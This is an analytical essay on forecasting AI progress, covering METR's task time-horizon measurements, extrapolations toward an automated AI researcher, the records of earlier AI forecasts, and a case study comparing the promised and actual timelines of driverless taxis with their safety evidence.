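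METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
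- P(t) is the model's chance of completing it.
- b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- H is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals H.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures give a b of about 0.58. If the same curve held at 99% success, the horizon would be about seven seconds. That estimate is too rough to take literally, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

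In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for systems whose main weakness is reliability. This is a fair criticism of the impression the chart may give, but a weaker one of the trend. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard mostly delays the predicted date.

A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

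METR has also been running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails. In February 2026, it estimated this length at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

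The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November and found that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times were twice too long, every model's horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. The analysis could not rule out bias from METR giving its harder tasks to more skilled people.

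In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points out that METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. I would not dismiss the chart for that, because it has tracked real improvement in programming. But the objection fully applies to using the chart to predict when an automated researcher will arrive.

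### From 16 hours to a working month

Here is how an extrapolation works. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time needed to get from H₀ to H₁ is

T = d × log₂(H₁/H₀)

From 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(10.4), or about 3.4 doublings. The date then depends on how fast the doublings come.

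| Doubling time | Basis | Months from March 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 figures, models since 2024 | 10 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Several later estimates | 14 | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | 22 | January 2028 |

The slowest rate is close to the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which already raised the possibility that the trend had sped up in 2024.

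The starting point matters as much as the rate. If the forecast started from Opus 4.6 instead, the two ends of that model's interval would be 3.6 doublings apart, which at four months per doubling would put the forecast dates more than 14 months apart. Requiring 80% success also moves the date, from May 2027 to the beginning of 2028, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours and reaching a month from there takes 5.4 doublings at the same rate.

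*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown that the forum post expected had not yet appeared. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours around April 2027. The agreement with the table's middle row is encouraging, though the two starting points come from different sets of tasks.

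If the horizon does reach a month in 2027, a model would complete about half of the self-contained, clearly specified software tasks that take a newcomer a month. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time, because newcomers spend much of their time learning how it works. The model might still be unable to do a month of anyone's job, which involves talking to colleagues, working out what needs doing and adapting when the goal changes.

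### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon and his colleagues had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, which was remarkable at the time. But these problems had fixed rules and answers that were easy to check, and most work has neither. Because he gave a date, everybody could see in 1985 that he had been wrong.

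*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might take over AI research by the end of 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of its descriptions of events had been more accurate. At that rate, progress the scenario expected in two years would take about three.

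Some of the misses were larger. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader noticed that one of the forecast's curves showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and Opus 4.5's was only two minutes longer.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. By December the best models could write a lot of good code, but a manager could not have given one a week's work and expected it to finish. A year later, coding agents do a large share of the programming at AI companies, so he seems to have predicted the right change but expected it too early.

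### Forecasts that came too late

Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though the superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance by then.

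AI systems have quickly reached high scores on benchmarks designed to stay difficult. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids, appeared in March 2025, when the best public systems scored only a few per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch corrected or removed faulty problems between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

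Even people close to the work were too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this "much too conservative" because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR later estimated a speedup of about two times at Anthropic.

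Most of the forecasts whose dates were too late concerned scores on tasks with checkable answers, while most of those whose dates were too early concerned whole jobs. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the pattern fits the gap between good scores and finished work in the coding trials and freelance projects. It suggests moving a forecast's date earlier if the claim is that AI will pass a test, and later if it is that AI will replace a person.

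### Keeping score

Few forecasters go back and check their predictions. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has checked them every January since. He labelled robots with dexterous hands "no earlier than 2030", and he uses "not in my lifetime" for anything he doesn't expect until after 1 January 2050.

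He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the next big thing in AI after deep learning. He later gave himself credit because LLMs became that thing in 2023, but admitted that he had expected a mixture of neural networks and symbolic reasoning instead. In his latest scorecard, from January 2026, he added predictions for the next ten years, including that robot hands will still be far clumsier than human ones in 2036.

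Brooks's record is a useful corrective to company roadmaps, but it makes sceptics look a little more accurate than they are. Brooks scores his own predictions, and a prediction that something won't happen before 2030 counts as correct every year until then unless the thing happens. Most new technologies also take a long time, which favours predictions of delay.

Probabilities are easier to grade than dates. The standard method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, while one who gave it 20% scores 0.04. Over many forecasts, being too sure that events will happen, or too sure that they won't, leads to a worse score.

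### Forecasters with money at stake

Most of the people who know the newest models best also own shares in the companies that make them. That is a reason to demand evidence from them, but it doesn't make what they say false. A chief executive who needs to raise money would predict rapid progress whether or not he expected it, so his prediction carries little information by itself, though his company's data can still be very informative.

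Evidence that hurts whoever publishes it is especially worth looking for. OpenAI disclosed in its November report that its agents fail three times out of four at one important kind of programming. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* bases much of the sceptical case on OpenAI's numbers and praises the company for releasing them.

Anthropic's evidence is harder to use. The company invited METR's autumn review while preparing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that rivals could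 have used it. That may be true, but outsiders have to take METR's word for more than they should.

METR has some interests of its own. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies pay for most of its work and that AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. Critics have interests too, since some sell newsletters and others have start-ups based on rival methods. Asking all of them for the numbers and their past forecasts is more useful than ranking them by how disinterested they are.

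### OpenAI's automated researcher

Before we can put a probability on OpenAI's promise, we have to define what would fulfill it. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected systems capable of "more advanced" research than an intern's. Fortune (2026) describes the later system as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's definition does not specify who chooses the questions.

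The stricter version set out earlier can serve as a test. To pass, a system must answer three-month research questions that people have chosen, for under $100,000 each and with very little human help, and outside referees must accept at least half of its answers.

The obstacles are unreliability over long tasks and, probably, the lack of a method for teaching research judgement. Money can improve reliability by paying for more practice and more attempts. It may also help researchers find that method, but nobody can say how much.

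On METR's trend, a task length of three months, or about 500 working hours, looks achievable. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach 500 hours in about June 2027 at the fastest rate in the table, November 2027 at the middle rate and November 2028 at the slowest.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research imply a much later date. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the October success rates given earlier (46% for tasks of two to four hours, 35% for four to eight) gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, it would reach 500 hours around January 2030. To reach 500 hours by March 2028, it would have to double about every 2.2 months.

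This calculation is rough because it relies on two points for each month, and OpenAI warns that researchers changed which tasks they delegated. Naam is more pessimistic still because he looks at the horizon for 80% success. He puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's chart. But these companies' researchers know their projects well, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might take a newcomer hours.

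The details of the two OpenAI reports support the same conclusion. In the first, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. In the second, success rates ranged from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Yet 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. Infobae reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in generating ideas for long.

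Judgement is also the weak point in independent tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved here too. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

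Another METR test compared what AI agents and people could achieve for the same money. Agents could spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. People needed roughly $2,500 of work for each further 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two of six models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Above a budget of at most $3,300, people achieved more for the same money. Both models are older than Astra, so that threshold has probably risen.

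Published forecasts differ widely. The AI Futures Project thinks a system that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not exist in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in a spring 2026 survey, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that it comes this century. These forecasts are about different capabilities. Full automation of AI research is harder than what OpenAI has promised, and the panel's AGI would have to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

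OpenAI allowed itself about 29 months to build the researcher. If it ran late by as much as the older dictation and driverless-vehicle programmes did, the researcher would arrive between early 2029 and the summer of 2030. But OpenAI delivered its intern on time, at least by its own measurements.

One way to estimate the claim's probability is to split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. The middle column below is a reasonable starting point, and the others show what an optimist and a sceptic might choose.

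| Condition, if those above it hold | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems can complete checkable tasks of three months half the time | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Referees accept half of the answers to real research questions | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost and human help stay within the limits | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| All three | 3% | 18% | 50% |

These estimates are judgements that the data don't determine. Writing them down helps two people who disagree find out where they differ. If the system also had to choose its own questions, the middle estimate for the second condition might fall to 25%, and the total to about 9%. The chance that OpenAI *announces* an automated researcher by March 2028 is much higher than any of these middle estimates, because the company will decide what counts as one.

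### What to look for in 2027

The best early sign will be OpenAI's success rate on its own tasks. If the task length at which its models succeed half the time keeps doubling every five months, it will be about seven hours in June 2027. If the company is on course for three-month tasks by its deadline, the length should be closer to 28 hours that month. A result near 28 hours would justify raising the probability of the first condition well above 50%, and a result near seven would justify cutting it to the sceptic's figure unless a new training method had just appeared.

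The most informative evidence on the second condition would come from outsiders who judge research without knowing whether a person or a model produced it. The estimate should rise if they start accepting models' experiments about as often as people's, or if OpenAI's researchers start crediting models with the central ideas behind new systems. It should fall if METR's horizon keeps climbing through 2027 but METR's staff still find little use for the evaluations that models design.

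At October's list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or about $150,000 over three months of working days. That already exceeds the cost limit, and those researchers were still doing much of the work themselves. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling fast, so the limit could be met, but only if the agents don't use up the savings by making more attempts.

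Longer safety pauses or cancelled data centres would push the date back but would be only weak evidence about whether the method works. A quiet change to the definition of "automated AI researcher" would be a worse sign.

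## The checks applied to driverless cars, 2015 to 2026

In the mid-2010s, car and technology companies promised driverless taxis by dates that have since passed, so we can test whether the same checks would have been useful to investors at the time.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi service in 2021, within a limited area, with mass-produced cars that have no steering wheel or pedals | Ford never launched it |
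| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Large fleets of driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla gave its first public rides without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026 |

Ford came closest to making a testable claim. It specified a task and a year, and said the car would have no human help on board. But it gave no price or safety standard, so Ford could have kept its promise with a service that crashed twice as often as human drivers. Musk was counting cars that Tesla's customers would own, and he expected a software update to turn them into taxis, which makes his figure less absurd than it looks. Tesla could build the cars, so the forecast depended almost entirely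 on the software.

The consultancy McKinsey estimated that the industry had raised about $100 billion by 2022, a figure Bloomberg Businessweek cited in *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*.

### Rare situations

Developers of driverless cars had enough money and a method that worked most of the time. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015, with a test driver ready to take over, and had 11 crashes. The main obstacle of the five kinds was therefore unreliability, especially in situations the cars had rarely or never encountered.

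Odd events cause driverless cars so much trouble because they are common as a group, but each kind is rare. Suppose there are a thousand kinds, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. It will meet an odd event about every thousand miles. Yet after 1.3 million miles, the chance that it has never met a particular kind is still 27% (e^(−1.3) ≈ 0.27), so its engineers will have no examples of about 270 kinds.

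In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded its record of her movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The test driver was looking at her phone.

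In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and steered the car to the kerb, dragging her 20 feet.

### Proving that a car is safe

The second obstacle was proving that driverless cars were safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that it was as safe as a human driver. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, a rate of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

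If a driverless car causes deaths at exactly this rate, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost the same as e^(−Fn). To be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than F, testers need a run without deaths so long that a car with rate F would achieve it only 5% of the time:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred driverless cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Google's 1.3 million miles without a death proved almost nothing, because a car as deadly as a human driver would have had a 99% chance of the same record, and a car ten times as deadly would have had an 87% chance.

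The 275 million miles is also a minimum. One death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they are safer takes about 11 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

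Later work qualifies these numbers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that RAND and two companies used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This affects the estimates in the billions but not the 275 million, which doesn't use a bell curve. In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher argues that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so the driving should be judged by how much confidence it adds to what engineers already had from their design work and earlier tests. It is hard to agree on how much confidence they should have had before the driving began.

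The industry could have afforded test drivers for 275 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that distance takes 11 million hours. If test drivers cost $30 an hour, the total is $330 million, a third of one per cent of the $100 billion. But the companies didn't have a finished car to test. They kept changing the software to fix its faults, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Test driving also only measures how safe a car is, and engineers still have to work out how to correct whatever goes wrong.

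### The evidence on offer in 2016

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving on California streets and parking itself. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself.

Ashok Elluswamy, who worked on the video and now runs Tesla's AI software, testified about it in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023), the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, a feature customers' cars didn't have. Drivers took control during practice runs, and the car hit a fence in one attempt to film it parking. Elluswamy said Tesla meant the video to show what it could build into the system, not what customers could already buy.

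The video was a staged demonstration, which is weak evidence even when nothing is misrepresented. A viewer in 2016 couldn't have known about the fence but could have asked how many attempts Tesla had made, whether the route had been mapped in advance, and whether the car could drive a route chosen by a stranger. Without those answers, the video gave little reason to expect a driverless taxi soon.

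Much better evidence was available, but few people followed it. California required companies to report how often their test cars gave up control or a driver took over. Google's first report, published in December 2015, listed 341 such events in about 424,000 miles. When Google replayed the drivers' interventions in a simulator, it found that the car would have hit something in 13 cases, or about once every 33,000 miles. Human drivers had one reported crash every 526,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to the car, since two of the 13 objects were traffic cones and people don't report every bump, but the gap was still large.

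The trend was more encouraging but also more misleading. In 2016 Google's cars went about 5,100 miles between these events, four times as far as in the first report. The distance only doubled over the next two years, probably because the engineers had fixed the most common faults first. At the earlier pace, it would have reached 526,000 miles in 2020. The measure was also poor, since each company decided what to count and most of the events would not have led to a crash.

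### What the money did

Argo AI, which was developing a driverless system for Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 when the two companies stopped funding it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up on robotaxis in December 2024.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines* that the two crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down Uber's and GM's programmes. This is a little too simple, because Uber resumed testing after its crash and sold the unit only in 2020, while GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. But a single rare failure could still destroy a good deal of investment, so it was risky to spend heavily on growth before the cars were reliable.

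Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept its funding and raised another $16 billion in February 2026. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues.

### What Waymo had besides money

Waymo made the task easier in several ways. Its engineers map each area in detail before the service opens, so the car has the locations of lanes and traffic lights in advance. Waymo did not carry the public on freeways until late 2025. The cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. When one kind of sensor misses something, another may detect it. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on the newest version, 42%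 fewer sensors than on the previous one. Waymo says the hardware for each car now costs less than $20,000.

These advantages don't fully explain Waymo's success, because Cruise also had lidar, detailed maps, a limited operating area and billions of dollars. Waymo had worked on the problem for longer and expanded more gradually. Cruise also made the consequences of its crash much worse by sending federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. California had already suspended Cruise's permits by the time the company admitted this. Two companies are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

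Tesla tried a harder version of the task. It relies on cameras without lidar, and for years it aimed for software that would work on nearly any road. Its driverless service began more than five years after Waymo's and also started in small areas.

### The position in late 2026

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the total to 14 cities. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. But *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows, from the official data behind that count, that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. Driverless taxis are therefore in ordinary use, though they may not be profitable.

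The evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers is now fairly strong. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compared Waymo's crashes in a federal database with police records of human crashes, matched by place, road type and vehicle type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% interval: 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

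Waymo has an obvious interest in that result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an outside check as a preprint in July 2026. From 2021 to 2024, the years it covered, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal database, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. With so few crashes, the range of uncertainty from chance alone is about 59% to 75%.

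IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's cars a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the comparison left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Empty cars affect injury counts more than crash counts, so the 68% reduction in crashes is safer to quote than the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS also found. Waymo also had fewer insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone's reading of incident reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries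 than human drivers.

None of these studies settles the question about deaths. EVwire reports that Waymo says it had driven over 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026 and was adding more than four million a week, so it must have passed 275 million around July. But the calculation behind that figure assumes no deaths, and an empty Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles. The Waymo wasn't to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include this crash.

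Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's. By November it offered rides with no supervisor in the car in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying the public in Austin and Dallas. In September Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). Waymo drives that far in about two days. Tesla's service may be safe, but to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate matched people's, it would have needed 1.6 million miles without a single reported crash.

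Chinese companies also run taxis without safety drivers. Baidu, the largest operator, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October. Pony.ai and WeRide have smaller services. Outsiders can see that these companies have removed the driver, but they can't compare the companies' crash rates with those of human drivers because China has no public crash database like the American one.

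### How the checks would have done

The most useful check in 2016 would have been to compare the cars' reliability with what the job required. Google's own report showed a large gap, and Kalra and Paddock showed that a few million test miles couldn't establish that a car was safe enough. Both were strong reasons to doubt that anyone would have large fleets in several cities by 2019 or 2021. The questions about demonstrations would have helped a careful viewer discount Tesla's video. The history of DARPA's self-driving vehicle would also have helped. It took about twice as long as promised, and doubling Ford's five-year forecast gives 2026, when driverless taxis became common in a number of American cities. The accuracy of that estimate was partly luck, because one old case doesn't usually give such a good one.

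Anyone who extended the trend in test drivers' interventions would have wrongly concluded that the cars needed only a few more years to drive as well as people everywhere.

Other checks could have made a reader too pessimistic. Kalra and Paddock called it "an impossible proposition" for a fleet of 100 cars to drive the miles needed to prove safety before release. A reader who overlooked those assumptions might have concluded that driverless taxis could never reach the public. Waymo started carrying passengers in small areas, collected evidence on crashes and injuries, and added cars as the record improved. Kalra and Paddock had themselves suggested pilot studies as a step before widespread use, so the pessimistic conclusion would have misread their paper.

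Investment was a poor guide to whether driverless cars were feasible. The $100 billion did not bring the cars by the promised dates. Argo's closure in 2022 did not show that the goal was out of reach, because Waymo had by then been carrying the public in Phoenix without a driver for two years.

Whether a sceptic was right also depends on what they predicted. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, so anyone who doubted in 2016 that cars would soon drive themselves anywhere was right. But anyone who predicted that no company would run a public driverless taxi service by 2021 was wrong, because Waymo was running one in Phoenix by then.
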